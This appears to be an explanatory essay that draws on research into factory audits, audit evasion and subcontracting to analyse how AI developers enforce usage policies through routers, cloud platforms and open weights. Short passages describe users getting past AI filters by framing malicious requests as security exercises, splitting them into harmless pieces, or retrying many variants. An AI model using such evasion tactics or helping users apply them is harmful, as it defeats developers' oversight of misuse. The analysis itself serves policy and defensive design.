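A buyer can also make it less expensive for a supplier to report a problem. Wang, de Véricourt and Sun (2024), in *Audit and Remediation Strategies in the Presence of Evasion Capabilities*, study a supplier that discovers a problem at a random time and can report it, conceal it or quietly fix it. The buyer chooses when to audit and how much of the repair bill to pay if the supplier reports the problem.

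In the best scheme they find, the buyer never asks the supplier to pay more towards a repair than hiding the problem would cost. With the costs from the illustration above, if hiding always worked, the supplier would pay at most 10 of the 40 needed to comply and the buyer would pay the rest. They credit the logic to a 1990 paper by the economist Malik on penalties and avoidance.

In each cycle of the scheme, the supplier's share of the repair bill starts low and rises over time, which rewards early reporting. Once the share reaches its cap, the buyer audits after a random delay. If the audit finds nothing, the share drops back and a new cycle begins. A fixed audit schedule is better only when hiding is costly and unreliable and the supplier could not afford the repair alone. According to Wang and colleagues, Levi's follows a simpler version of the principle. It ends its contract with a supplier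 that tries to conceal a failure but works on a solution with one that discloses it.

A developer could similarly spare an intermediary, such as a router, that reports an abusive customer and suspend one that covers for a customer. The comparison is limited because a buyer can pay for a fire door, but there is often nothing to repair after a user has obtained malware.

### Controlling the second tier or delegating it

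Many violations happen at factories that the buyer has no contract with. In *Managing Social Responsibility in Multitier Supply Chains*, Huang, Song and Swinney (2022) add such a factory to the model. This tier 2 supplier sells to a tier 1 supplier, which sells to the buyer. A violation at tier 2 harms all three firms, and each decides how much to spend on preventing one.

The buyer's best strategy is one of three extremes: working with tier 2 directly while tier 1 does nothing, leaving the work entirely to tier 1, or accepting that neither will do any. Free-riding may help explain why sharing the work goes badly. If one firm improves conditions at tier 2, the other benefits without paying and so has less reason to contribute. Some kinds of pressure from consumers, campaigners or governments can also lower the standard at tier 2 in the model.

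A buyer's choice between controlling a distant factory directly and delegating to its direct (tier 1) supplier depends largely on cost and on who suffers from a violation, as Song explains in *How to Achieve Sustainable Supply Chains*, an article from Duke University's Fuqua School of Business. The buyer has more expertise and a stronger incentive than the tier 1 supplier, but direct control is expensive. Delegation is cheaper, but the supplier tends to under-invest because the buyer bears most of the harm from a scandal, a problem economists call moral hazard. According to Song, more than 90% of buyers delegate. General Motors, for example, left standards at Kunshan Zhongrong, a Chinese metal plant, to its tier 1 supplier Dicastal. In 2014, metal dust exploded at the plant after workers' warnings had gone unheeded.

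A separate model, in *Control versus Delegation in Responsible Sourcing*, supports the idea that the buyer's exposure matters. The buyer can either purchase a component itself (control) or leave the purchase to its manufacturer (delegation). It prefers control when publicised violations would cost it a lot and delegation when they would cost it little. In between, either can be best. Control in this sense is a bigger step than supervising somebody else's supplier.

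Guided delegation lies between the two. The buyer gives tier 1 detailed standards and may reserve the right to approve tier 1's choice of suppliers. Mattel used this approach for paint. In 2007 its Hong Kong manufacturer ran out of yellow pigment and bought paint from a firm that wasn't on the approved list. The paint contained lead, and the recall of millions of toys cost Mattel about $110 million, according to Duke University's Fuqua School of Business.

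In *Effect of Guided Delegation and Information Proximity on Multitier Responsible Sourcing*, Tang and Song (2023) conclude from another three-tier model that guided delegation pays off only alongside compliance audits. Delegating the audits to tier 1 as well often doesn't raise the buyer's profit, and when it does raise profit, it also raises the risk of a violation. Tier 1 may have reasons to conceal a problem below it. Wang and colleagues mention Quaker Pet Group, a large Walmart supplier that falsified its order forms when one of its own suppliers could not pass Walmart's inspections.

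OpenAI's approval rule for intermediaries is a form of guided delegation, so Tang and Song's result suggests that OpenAI should keep doing its own traffic checks rather than rely on the router's reports.

### A rule passing through three intermediaries

A second illustration, also with invented numbers, shows how much such a check could add. Suppose a rule has to pass through three intermediaries, which pass it on and enforce it with probabilities of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5. If their failures are independent, meaning that one firm's failure doesn't change the probability of another's, the whole chain holds in only 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 31.5% of cases, even though two of the three firms do their job most of the time.

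The chain fails in 68.5% of cases. If the developer runs its own check that catches 60% of these failures, coverage rises by 41.1 percentage points to 72.6%. Improving the weakest intermediary from 0.5 to 0.7 instead would raise coverage only to 44.1%.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that failures are independent. If failures overlap as much as possible, so that the better intermediaries fail only in cases where the weakest one also fails, the chain holds in 50% of cases. If they overlap as little as possible, it holds in only 10%. Each firm's average performance is the same in both scenarios, so separate figures for each tier are not enough to establish how well the whole chain works.

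Correlation between the intermediaries can therefore help, but coverage falls when the developer's check tends to miss the same cases they do. A user who spreads requests across many accounts, for example, may escape both the router's controls and the developer's monitoring. If the check catches only 20% of the cases that the intermediaries miss, coverage in the original example falls from 72.6% to 45.2%. A developer that tests its check on typical misuse, rather than on the misuse that gets past intermediaries, will probably overestimate how much the check adds.

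The intermediaries may also free-ride, enforcing the rule less once the developer is checking. If their probabilities fell to 0.8, 0.5 and 0.3, the chain alone would hold in 12% of cases, and the developer's check would raise coverage to 64.8%. Even if the intermediaries stopped enforcing the rule, the check would cover 60% of cases, nearly twice what the chain alone achieved at the original probabilities. On these numbers, direct control beats pure delegation, provided the developer can see the traffic and has the resources to inspect it.

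### What a developer can observe

With a direct account, the developer sees every request and knows which customer sent it, so the audit rate can approach 100%. In the first illustration, though, an audit rate of 100% only made complying as cheap as hiding. For a developer, the rate that matters is how often its system recognises a violation in the requests it receives. A user can present a malicious request as a security exercise or break it into harmless-looking pieces, and either is much easier than keeping a second set of factory accounts.

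The penalty for being caught also varies widely. An integrator whose product depends on one model could lose its business if it lost access, while someone with a free account may lose only the time it takes to register another. If the penalty in the first illustration is 10 instead of 100, the supplier never hides, because it loses at most 10 by violating openly. Developers should therefore expect concealment mainly from customers who would lose a lot if caught, and open violations from users who can easily replace their accounts.

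On most cloud platforms, the developer does not see requests and depends on what the platform does or reports. *Motivating Supplier Social Responsibility under Incomplete Visibility*, by Kraft, Valdés and Zheng, describes a buyer in a similar position, where only the supplier knows its true standard of conduct. The buyer starts with a belief about that standard and then observes a signal, such as an audit report, which shows conduct only at one point in time. A developer may have even less information if the platform sends it no regular report.

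When many users share a router's key, the developer cannot tell who wrote a request, so a user who breaks the rules may lose nothing. Safety identifiers shift some of the penalty back to that user. The router may have a stronger incentive than the tier 1 suppliers Song describes, because losing a popular model would hurt its business directly. But the developer would also lose the revenue it earns from the router. In Plambeck and Taylor's model, a buyer audits only because the expected damage from an unsafe factory exceeds the buyer's profit on the order. By the same reasoning, a developer has less reason to look closely at a large router than at a small one that exposes it to the same harm.

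When a developer releases a model's weights, the audit rate falls to roughly zero and the developer can no longer withdraw access. Anyone who openly breaks the licence faces almost no consequences, so the formal models predict that violators won't hide what they do. Of the strategies in Huang, Song and Swinney's model, direct control is unavailable, and delegation to whoever redistributes the weights depends on a licence that the developer can rarely enforce.

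### Assumptions that do not carry over

The factory models assume that compliance is expensive for the supplier. Many AI users never wanted to write malware, so a ban on it doesn't burden them. The models apply better to the minority who want a forbidden output, and to integrators and routers, for which filtering and identity checks are expensive.

Detection can also come later than in Plambeck and Taylor's model, where the buyer audits before it purchases and so prevents the harm when it catches a violation. A filter that blocks a request also prevents the harm, but a review of stored logs may identify a malware author only after the model has supplied the code. The 60% catch rate in the second illustration would then measure the share of offenders the developer could punish, which may be much higher than the share of harm it prevents.

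The advice on prices is harder to transfer because a buyer pays its supplier, whereas a developer is paid by the integrator. A buyer can cut its supplier's profit by paying less, and a developer could cut an integrator's profit by charging more. Either way, the other party has less profit to protect and so less reason to hide violations. But the supplier in Plambeck and Taylor's model has only one buyer, while an integrator can switch to a rival developer or to open weights, where the original policy no longer applies.

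Finally, the supplier in these models chooses once, whereas an AI user can send a thousand versions of a request in an afternoon and keep the one that works. If a filter catches 95% of attempts and each attempt is independent, a user who tries 20 times has about a 64% chance of getting through at least once. The developer can respond by updating its filter or suspending the account after repeated failures, so the outcome depends on how quickly each side learns, which none of these models includes.

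## What factory audit records show about supplier codes

Brands and auditing firms have kept records of factory inspections since the 1990s, and a few have let researchers analyse them. A record usually lists the violations an auditor found on one visit, sometimes with an overall score or grade. With enough records, researchers can compare a factory's first audit with its later ones, or work out what the best-scoring factories have in common. But the records leave out whatever the auditor missed, and in formal models, more auditing can lead suppliers to hide more.

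### Whether audited factories improve

*Does Monitoring Improve Labor Standards?* (Locke, Qin and Brause, 2006) uses Nike's records on more than 800 suppliers in 51 countries. One of Nike's two ratings of these suppliers was the M-Audit, a detailed inspection that its compliance staff carried out from 2002. It covered more than 80 items on hiring, pay, communication and the treatment of workers, and gave a score out of 100. The 575 factories that had at least one M-Audit averaged 65 on their first. Among the 117 that had a second, the average rose from 64 to 70.

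Nike's local compliance managers also gave each supplier a grade from A to D, based on everything the company knew from its visits and inspections. Locke and colleagues compared the first and latest grades of 763 factories. The grade had risen at 22% of them, stayed the same at 42% and fallen at 36%.

Nike's staff recorded progress on one measure, the M-Audit, and decline on the other, the managers' grades. Locke and colleagues suggest that the M-Audit relied on documents, and that factories had learned to prepare their paperwork and perhaps coach their workers, while the managers graded what they saw on the factory floor. Nike employees told them much the same. A more innocent explanation for the falling grades is that Nike had become more demanding, so a factory could lose a grade without treating anyone worse. A factory that started with an A also could not rise. The grades are therefore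 weak evidence that conditions deteriorated, but they don't support a claim of broad improvement.

Hewlett-Packard (HP) looked like a more promising case. It adopted a supplier code in 2002 without waiting for a scandal, and many of its suppliers were large multinational firms. Distelhorst, Locke and colleagues (2015), in *Production goes global, compliance stays local*, analysed 484 audits of 261 HP supplier factories in 14 countries, dating from 2005 to January 2009. They counted a factory as compliant on an item only if auditors found neither a major nor a minor breach. Among factories with at least two audits, compliance rose significantly on 12 of 20 items. These six give an idea of the range:

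| Item | Compliant at first audit | Compliant at latest audit |
|---|---|---|
| Non-discrimination | 50% | 75% |
| Occupational health and safety | 39% | 58% |
| Emergency preparedness | 20% | 31% |
| Freedom of association | 81% | 95% |
| Working hours | 22% | 30% |
| Wages and benefits | 57% | 57% |

The rise in working-hours compliance is small enough that it could be due to chance, and wages did not change. Cost is a likely reason. A factory pays once for a machine guard but every month for shorter hours and higher wages. Many suppliers also rely on overtime to fill their orders. A plastics manufacturer with 100 workers told LeBaron and colleagues that it used overtime to handle orders of 50 containers a month. Low piece rates also leave workers dependent on the extra hours.

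The most careful audits in this literature come from the Fair Wear Foundation, a Dutch non-profit in which unions and labour-rights groups hold half the board seats. Its teams of three local specialists spend an average of 9.5 person-days on each factory and interview workers off site beforehand. *Do Codes of Conduct Improve Worker Rights in Supply Chains?* (Egels-Zandén and Lindholm, 2015) covers 43 garment factories that Fair Wear had audited at least twice, on average 26 months apart. The average number of violations fell 15%, from 22.1 to 18.8.

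Individual factories changed more than that average suggests, in both directions. Every factory where auditors had found children working had improved by the second audit, but in each of the eight areas of the code, roughly a tenth of the factories or more got worse. Egels-Zandén and Lindholm conclude that audits get factories to correct violations, but that keeping compliant factories compliant is harder. They also think this explains why people who run audit programmes tend to believe in them. Follow-up audits concentrate on earlier violations, many of which the factory has fixed, and the people running the programme can easily treat new violations as a reason for another audit.

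An AI developer that approves an intermediary once could make the same mistake. A router's controls might be good when OpenAI reviews them and lapse a year later, so how well the approval rule works will depend partly on whether OpenAI repeats its reviews.

### How factories pass audits they should fail

The best-known methods of audit evasion are simple. A factory keeps two sets of books, one with the real hours and wages and one for the auditor. Managers coach workers on what to say, which is easy when the auditor has announced the visit. The factory also moves work that would fail an inspection to a "shadow factory" that the auditor doesn't know about.

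LeBaron and colleagues collected accounts of all these practices. They surveyed 31 vendors at the 2012 Canton Fair, a large trade fair in southern China, and interviewed 38 auditors and representatives of companies that hire them in North America and London. Only two interviewees said anything positive about the power of audits to raise standards. Some suppliers bought monitoring data to back up false pollution figures. The campaign group China Labor Watch had obtained instructions from a Walmart packaging supplier on how to adjust safety records and how workers should lie about their pay and hours.

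Some factories hire former auditors as consultants, and some of their advice is harmless. For example, when one brand wanted fire extinguishers 36 inches from the ground and another wanted them at 32, the consultant suggested installing two hooks and moving the extinguisher before each visit.

Interviews like these can show that evasion happens and how it works, but not how common it is, particularly as LeBaron and colleagues chose their vendors deliberately and not at random. In *Private Regulation of Labor Standards in Global Supply Chains* (2021), Sarosh Kuruvilla, a labour scholar at Cornell University, estimates that about 45% of more than 40,000 audits that a single firm conducted between 2011 and 2017 rested on false or unreliable information.

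That estimate is drawn from audit files, so it can include only deception that left some trace in them and misses forgeries good enough to fool everyone. But it is a share of audits, not of violations, and a factory with an invented payroll may still have given accurate information about its chemicals or fire exits.

The HP study is more reassuring about the quality of audits. Distelhorst and colleagues visited 45 supplier factories in seven countries and found only a handful of discrepancies with HP's reports, such as two plants in Southeast Asia where auditors had applied looser limits on working hours. HP's staff and outside firms had both audited the same 29 factories, and gave them similar scores on labour standards (56% and 51% compliant). Distelhorst and colleagues add that suppliers were evidently not deceiving auditors very well, since the auditors found so many violations.

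That last argument is weaker than it looks. A factory may admit to 65-hour weeks to hide 80-hour ones. A factory that shows HP false books will presumably show the same ones to an outside firm, so agreement between two auditors suggests that they apply similar standards, not that either saw everything. The researchers' own visits are better evidence, though they too visited as guests.

A certificate can be unreliable even about something as visible as a fire exit. In August 2012 the Italian certification company RINA certified the Ali Enterprises garment factory in Karachi under SA8000, a standard for decent working conditions run by the New York organisation Social Accountability International. RINA relied on an inspection by a local firm. About three weeks later, on 11 September, a fire killed more than 250 workers, many of them trapped behind barred windows and locked doors. In 2020 a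 Pakistani court found that arsonists had started the fire as part of an extortion attempt. No auditor could have foreseen the arson, but SA8000 was supposed to ensure that workers could escape a fire.

The failure at Tazreen Fashions was different because the auditor saw at least part of the danger. According to an account that LeBaron and colleagues relay, the inspection company Underwriters Laboratories audited the factory for Walmart two months before the fire there. It noted safety problems but did not recommend that the factory close or that Walmart stop buying from it, and production continued. Auditors had also visited factories in the Rana Plaza building before it collapsed.

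Even rigorous audits miss some violations at factories that aren't trying very hard to hide them. Egels-Zandén and Lindholm examined Fair Wear's findings for all 229 factories it audited between 2004 and 2012. None fully complied with health and safety requirements, 88% had problems with working hours and 81% with wages. Yet auditors recorded discrimination against union members or interference with unions at only 4% of factories, harassment at 2% and gender discrimination at 12%, although local unions and other groups had told Fair Wear that all three were serious risks in those countries. Such violations are harder to detect because a supervisor who threatens union organisers leaves nothing for an auditor to measure, unlike a corridor that is too narrow.

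In the table of HP results above, freedom of association has the highest compliance of the six items, at 95%, but it is also the kind of standard that audits are worst at checking. HP's auditors judged it against local law, and Chinese law greatly restricted independent unions. A factory could therefore be rated fully compliant in a place where workers had little freedom to organise.

Kuruvilla, Liu, Li and Chen treat this invisibility as part of a wider problem in *Field Opacity and Practice-Outcome Decoupling* (2020). Brands can't see much of what suppliers do, they use many different codes and practices at once, and a factory's conditions have many causes. A brand can therefore run an elaborate compliance programme for years without learning which parts of it help workers.

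AI usage policies also mix rules that are easy to check with rules that are hard to check. A filter can look for malware in a request much as an auditor looks for a missing machine guard. OpenAI's rule that a human must review high-stakes hiring decisions is harder to check, as freedom of association is in a factory, because a filter can't see whether anyone in the customer's office really reviews the decision. A low count of violations of such a rule would be very little evidence that customers follow it.

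### Who audits and who pays

Audit findings also depend on who carries out the audit and who pays for it. *Codes in Context* (Toffel, Short and Ouellet, 2014) analysed 44,383 audits that one large auditing firm carried out for 511 buyers between 2004 and 2009, covering 21,836 factories in 47 countries. The average audit recorded 6.4 violations. Audits recorded significantly more violations when the buyer, an agent, a vendor or a licensee paid for them than when the factory did. Audit teams with more training also recorded more violations.

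Conflict of interest is the obvious explanation for the effect of payment, since an auditor who depends on a factory for repeat business has a reason to be lenient. But buyers may also be more willing to pay for an audit when they already suspect a problem. The study controls for the factory's industry, its country's wealth and the number of auditors, a rough measure of factory size, but it can't control for buyers' suspicions. A randomised trial with pollution auditors in India is a cleaner test.

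In *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016) studied the auditors more closely, using nearly 17,000 audits. They found that auditors reported fewer violations when the supplier paid for the audit, when a member of the team had inspected the factory before, when the team had less training or experience, and when the team was all male. In a separate study, Toffel and colleagues found the same pattern for payment and training, but no significant effect for the auditors' years at the firm.

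A factory's audit scores can therefore appear to improve because a different team did the audit. The effect of payment also suggests that a router investigating its own customers will find fewer violations than an investigator paid by the developer would.

### Where factories comply

In HP's records, a factory's country was the best predictor of its compliance. Distelhorst and colleagues compared 77 factories in China with 34 in other developing countries and 26 in high-income ones. They adjusted for the number of audits, training programme participation, product type, the supplier's importance to HP and whether it published a social responsibility report. After adjustment, labour compliance was 26 percentage points higher in the other developing countries than in China, and 40 points higher in the high-income countries. None of the factory's own characteristics made a clear difference.

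Distelhorst and colleagues attribute the gap to local institutions. A strong labour inspectorate can fine a factory for a problem that a private auditor has found, and independent unions and campaigners can report abuses or help to fix them. China's regulators were about as effective as those of the other developing countries in the sample, but its civil society was much less free, so the researchers suspect that unions and campaigners matter a good deal. But China makes up one of the three groups by itself, so the statistics can't separate the effect of its civil society from the effect of anything else that sets Chinese factories apart.

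Toffel and colleagues compared factories in 47 countries. They measured each national characteristic in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely the factories in the sample differ on it. One standard deviation more press freedom went with 1.7 fewer violations per audit, or 27% below the average. The same increase in legal protection of workers' collective rights went with 0.4 fewer. Factories in countries that had ratified more international labour treaties also did slightly better, although that result is borderline. The number of international campaign groups in a country made no significant difference.

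The buyer's home country also seemed to matter. Factories had about one fewer violation for each additional unit on a measure of how socially minded the public there was. This is the main quantitative support for the idea that informed consumers can improve conditions in distant factories, and it is not very solid. The measure came from six survey questions, most of them about the environment and none about labour. Buyers from the United States commissioned 81% of the audits, and German and Canadian buyers commissioned most of the rest, so the result comes largely from comparing three countries whose retailers differ in many other ways.

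A factory's country also explains only a small part of the variation in audit results, despite the emphasis on country effects. In Toffel and colleagues' data, less than a tenth of the variation in violations is between countries, and the rest is between audits in the same country. Among Nike's suppliers, an index of the rule of law accounted for 9% of the variation in first M-Audit scores.

Vandenbroucke collects evidence on other factors associated with better compliance. In a study of 3,276 suppliers by Bird and colleagues, unionised suppliers improved their scores 20% faster than non-unionised ones, while factories that paid by the piece were less likely to improve. In Cambodia, Oka found that unionised garment factories complied better on wages, hours and leave, though the difference was less clear for safety. Reputation-conscious buyers also had more compliant suppliers.

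The buyer's willingness to pay seems to matter too. Mattel's code brought drastic improvements at first, when the company shared the cost with its suppliers. Mattel's commitment began to fade after three years because it was spending far more on compliance than its competitors.

The evidence on repeated inspection is mixed. Toffel and colleagues found fewer violations at each successive audit of a factory, which could mean that factories were improving or that they were learning what auditors look for. HP's suppliers did not comply better when they were audited more, but HP sent auditors most often to the factories it considered riskiest, so the extra audits may still have helped. Nike's suppliers scored higher when the company's staff visited more often. Locke and colleagues got the same result after leaving out visits by compliance staff, which suggests that something other than inspection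 explains the higher scores. They think that visiting production and purchasing staff built trust with factory managers and helped the factories schedule work better, so that they needed less overtime.

If the pattern in domestic law carries over to AI, usage policies should work best where they prohibit what is already illegal. Writing malware to attack someone is a crime in most countries, so a user who ignores OpenAI's ban on it still has some reason to hesitate. A ban on using a model's outputs to train a competitor has no comparable law to back it up.

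### What 33 studies add up to

Vandenbroucke's review sorts the findings of its 33 studies by the right each finding concerns. A study can appear in more than one row or column of the count.

| Outcome | Studies finding improvement | Studies finding no effect | Studies finding harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health and safety | 7 | 3 | 2 |
| Wages | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Working hours | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Freedom of association | 0 | 5 | 2 |
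| Employment relationship | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| All labour rights together | 5 | 9 | 0 |

Codes seem to help most often with safety and fail most consistently on freedom of association. One of the three favourable results on wages is that codes made workers more likely to receive the minimum wage but did not raise wages in general. Vandenbroucke writes that working hours tend to improve along with safety and wages, but the review's own count contains no study that found this, and the HP and Fair Wear records contain no significant improvement either. The count is probably more reliable than Vandenbroucke's statement.

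The failure on freedom of association has several plausible explanations, which may all be true. Suppliers can't override national law, which banned independent unions in some of the countries studied. Codes focus on what auditors can measure. And companies tend to treat workers' bargaining power as a marginal issue, according to Vandenbroucke. Unlike safety improvements, a union changes the relationship between managers and workers.

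Counting studies has its limits because the studies are not all independent. Two of the 33 draw on HP's archive, two on Fair Wear's, and two on the same 34 interviews at a single factory that made shoes for Reebok. The two HP studies also conflict on wages, at least as Vandenbroucke classifies them. One counts as evidence of better wages, while Distelhorst and colleagues found wage compliance stuck at 57%.

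The findings also depend on the method. Sixteen of the studies use audit reports, 25 use interviews or surveys, and some use both. Some of the most favourable results come from a study of Mattel's audits, which found progress across the board, and a study based on four clothing companies' sustainability reports, which found high compliance. The interviews at the Reebok supplier, by contrast, found no substantial improvement. Unsurprisingly, companies' own documents give a more favourable picture than their suppliers' workers do. But workers can be unreliable too, since some protect their managers out of fear or in the hope of a reward. Vandenbroucke puts more trust in studies that compare several kinds of source, and in audits run by public bodies or by non-profits such as Fair Wear.

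Egels-Zandén's research on nine Chinese toy factories that supplied Swedish retailers avoids some of these problems. It drew on more than 100 interviews with workers in 2004. None of the nine factories complied with the retailers' codes, and two-thirds broke all but one of the standards studied. Critics of auditing often cite this result. In 2009 Egels-Zandén interviewed workers at the same suppliers again, without notice, away from the factory and after hours, and found that conditions had improved.

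Suppliers that began by deceiving auditors had apparently made real changes by the second visit, five years later. This is hard to reconcile with the view, which LeBaron and colleagues come close to, that audits mainly protect the companies that commission them. But Vandenbroucke's summary of the follow-up lists several reasons for the changes, including closer surveillance by buyers, more trusting relationships with them, and developments outside the codes. Nine factories are too few to separate the effects of these.

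The critics' argument about who controls the process is better supported. Brands decide which suppliers to audit and how far down the chain to look, and many stop at the first tier. LeBaron and colleagues found that companies expected their direct suppliers to audit the next tier, but many of the suppliers they spoke to didn't. Conditions can therefore improve somewhat at the factories auditors visit without improving at all at the others.

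### Why audit records cannot establish cause

The HP and Fair Wear studies can't show what a code changed because they have no comparison group of unaudited factories, a limitation reported in both. Conditions might have improved anyway because wages were rising, governments were passing new laws or suppliers were replacing old equipment. Toffel and colleagues say they don't address this question because every factory in their data was subject to a code.

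The factories in an audit archive are not a random sample. HP concentrated its audits on suppliers it considered risky. Nike was more likely to re-audit its strategic partners, which tended to score well, and factories in countries with weak legal systems, which tended to score badly. Suppliers usually disappear from the records when a brand drops them, so if brands drop the worst ones, the average score rises even if no factory improves.

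Audit records can also understate improvement. A supplier may improve conditions before its first audit to win the contract. Since that audit is the baseline, the records would miss the improvement. Egels-Zandén and Lindholm suggest that this could explain why factories under a code tend to have better conditions than others, even though they improve little from one audit to the next. Another possible explanation is that reputation-conscious brands choose better factories.

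A partial remedy is to compare factories that have a code with factories that don't. Bartley and Egels-Zandén did this with 192 factories in Indonesia and relied on union representatives instead of auditors for information about conditions. They found some differences, but according to Vandenbroucke, it remained unclear whether the codes caused them.

Factories may also hide violations, and a comparison group would not correct for this if factories with a code have more reason to hide them. A little more hiding could explain the entire fall in recorded violations that Egels-Zandén and Lindholm observed in the Fair Wear audits, from an average of 22.1 to 18.8. If auditors found 80% of violations on their first visit, the actual average was about 27.6. If the factories then changed nothing but hid violations better, so that auditors found only 68% the second time, the recorded average would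 fall to 18.8. Nothing suggests that this happened, and Fair Wear's auditors are harder to fool than most, but the records alone can't rule it out.

A developer that counts suspended accounts has the same difficulty, but it can also send forbidden requests through a router from an ordinary-looking account and measure how many get caught. Brands have no equivalent test, because nobody can plant a locked fire exit in a factory to see whether the auditor finds it.

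## What order records show about subcontracting beyond the first tier

An audit record describes one factory, but that factory can send an order elsewhere after the audit. Order records track where the goods are made. Researchers rarely see these records, but one large set shows which orders suppliers passed to unapproved factories.

### Why a code can stop at the first factory

Walmart's order was passed on twice before it reached the Tazreen factory. After the fire there, Walmart said a supplier had subcontracted the work against its policies. But those policies bound only companies under contract with Walmart, and Tuba, which owned Tazreen, had only an order from Simco.

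Tuba's decision to shift work between its own factories fits a wider pattern. *Unboxing the Ready Made Garments (RMG) sector of Bangladesh* (Chowdhury and Shajahan, 2021) describes exporters that set up a second factory that does not meet all compliance requirements and transfer orders there to cut costs. An auditor could correctly pass the first factory without learning anything about the second.

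Other subcontractors have no tie to the exporter beyond the order itself. *Beyond the Tip of the Iceberg* (Labowitz and Baumann-Pauly, 2015) reports that Bangladesh's direct exporters deal with foreign brands in dollars and can get export credit, while the factories beneath them work in local currency, on very thin margins and without a foreign buyer. A brand's threat to stop ordering has little effect on these factories because they never had orders from it. Margins also shrink each time a factory passes an order on. Since rent, power and machinery are fixed costs, the last factory saves on labour.

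Suppliers often accept more work than they can sew because they fear they will lose the next order if they refuse one. In the order records, one factory delivered more than three times its stated monthly capacity to a single customer.

### What predicted unauthorised subcontracting

*Can Brands Claim Ignorance?* (Caro, Lane and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca, 2021) analysed 32,477 orders that an unnamed sourcing company in Asia handled between October 2013 and May 2014. The company places orders with factories on behalf of brands and supervises production. Most of the orders were for mass-market clothes sold by lesser-known North American brands. The company keeps a list of factories that have passed a building inspection. An order counted as unauthorised subcontracting if the supplier sent it to a factory not on that list without informing the buyer.

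The company's staff already checked the garments in every order during production. If a supplier had sent the work elsewhere, it told the staff where, and they checked the garments there. After the Rana Plaza collapse, one of the company's business lines began recording this information. It did not tell the suppliers about the record or penalise them, so they had little reason to lie.

Suppliers subcontracted 36.4% of the orders without authorisation. Of the 226 factories, 128 never did so, 72 did it with some orders and 26 did it with every order. The 72 factories handled 58% of all orders and subcontracted about half of those without authorisation, so they accounted for roughly four-fifths of the unauthorised subcontracting. A buyer that dropped the 26 factories would have removed less than a fifth of it.

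The strongest predictor of whether a factory subcontracted an order was whether it had subcontracted the previous one. If it had, it was 31 percentage points more likely to subcontract the next, other things being equal. This may be because of backlogs, since a factory that is too busy for one order is probably still too busy for the next. Factories may also decide in batches, since it makes little sense to sew a shirt in blue and subcontract the same shirt in red. Caro and colleagues could not tell which explanation mattered more.

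Price mattered less, but as critics of the brands would expect, the chance of unauthorised subcontracting rose by about 3 percentage points when an order paid 25% less than the factory usually got for that kind of garment. In Plambeck and Taylor's model of audit evasion, a lower price can make a supplier behave better, but only if the supplier is putting effort into hiding violations, and these suppliers were not.

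In the order records, suppliers were more likely to subcontract orders with longer deadlines. For a basic garment ordered six months ahead, the chance was 18% higher than for the average order. By contrast, *Hidden subcontracting in the garment industry* (2015), a fact sheet from the Dutch research group SOMO, attributes subcontracting to pressure for fast delivery, low prices and unstable relationships between buyers and suppliers. Caro and colleagues suggest that plain T-shirts and similar goods have long deadlines and are also the easiest for a small workshop to sew. Fast fashion may still increase subcontracting, because only 5% of the orders had a deadline of six weeks or less, too few to rule it out.

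Orders from major brands were about 8 percentage points less likely to end up at unlisted factories. However, those brands placed only 2.2% of the orders, so the study is mainly about lesser-known companies. Some of the unlisted factories may also have had decent conditions but no certificate.

### Whether brands can claim ignorance

To test whether a buyer could have foreseen the problem, Caro and colleagues fitted simple statistical models to the earlier orders and used them to predict the later ones. They repeated the test with different amounts of earlier data, which produced the ranges below.

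| Information used | Later orders predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| None (assume that no order is passed on) | 48–62% |
| Details of the order, such as price and deadline | 51–67% |
| Order details and the factory's past rate | 82–85% |
| Order details and what happened to the previous order | 92–94% |

For suppliers with no record, a separate model used their visible characteristics to predict whether they would subcontract without authorisation, and its predictions were right 63% to 80% of the time.

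Caro and colleagues conclude that buyers could have used information they already had to predict correctly, for at least four in five orders, whether the work would be subcontracted. This slightly overstates what buyers' records contain. Any buyer records prices and deadlines, but predictions based on them are barely better than guessing. Nearly all the accuracy comes from the factory's history, which was available only because the sourcing company had begun to write down what suppliers were already telling its staff. A brand without such notes could honestly say that it did not know where a particular order had gone, but it would find it harder to defend never having asked.

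The forecasts also depend on suppliers being honest. Once a buyer uses the forecasts to cancel orders, suppliers have a reason to stop telling the truth, and the historical records become less reliable. Caro and colleagues raise this risk and suggest making it easier for decent subcontractors to get onto the approved list.

An AI developer could similarly ask its routers which other services they supply. Routers would probably answer most honestly before the developer began suspending anyone over their answers. OpenAI's approval rule makes it riskier for a router to supply an unapproved reseller, which gives the router more reason not to disclose it.

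### Counting the factories off the list

The order records cover one company's suppliers. Labowitz and Baumann-Pauly, of New York University's Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, tried to count all the garment factories in Bangladesh. They merged five lists, from the government, two trade associations and two safety programmes, and removed the duplicates they could find. That left 7,179 factories, more than the earlier estimates of 4,000 to 4,500. Only about 3,200 obtained the permit that a factory needs to import cloth duty-free for an export order. The researchers concluded that about half of the factories supplied foreign brands indirectly.

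Official lists omit unregistered workshops, so in June 2015 survey teams walked every street of Tongi and Rampura, two sub-districts of Dhaka. Of the 479 factories they found, 153 (32%) were informal subcontractors, meaning they were not registered anywhere and produced at least partly for export. These subcontractors had 55 workers on average.

In *The Bulk of the Iceberg*, Anner and Bair (2016) found that the merged list still included the five factories destroyed in the Rana Plaza collapse. It also contained duplicates and a data-entry mistake that added 335,000 workers to the total. In Tongi and Rampura, the survey teams had located only 140 of the 377 factories on the list. Anner and Bair estimated that the list was at least 2,000 factories too long. They noted that even 1,000 informal workshops of 55 people each would employ under 1.5% of a workforce they put at 3.85 million.

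The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights (2016) replied that the list was a snapshot of what official sources had reported in late 2014, which included some closed factories and missed unregistered ones. It also objected that its critics had done no fieldwork. Six other scholars (Fine, Bartley and colleagues, 2016) wrote that the center had still not engaged with the criticisms.

The critics have the better case on the length of the list. Soon afterwards, one of the trade associations surveyed its 4,296 members and found that 1,163 no longer existed, as the center itself reported in *New Data On the Number of Factories in Bangladesh* (2016). But the survey also found 872 members that were producing without regularly taking export permits. The center counts these as official subcontractors, and they made up 28% of the active membership.

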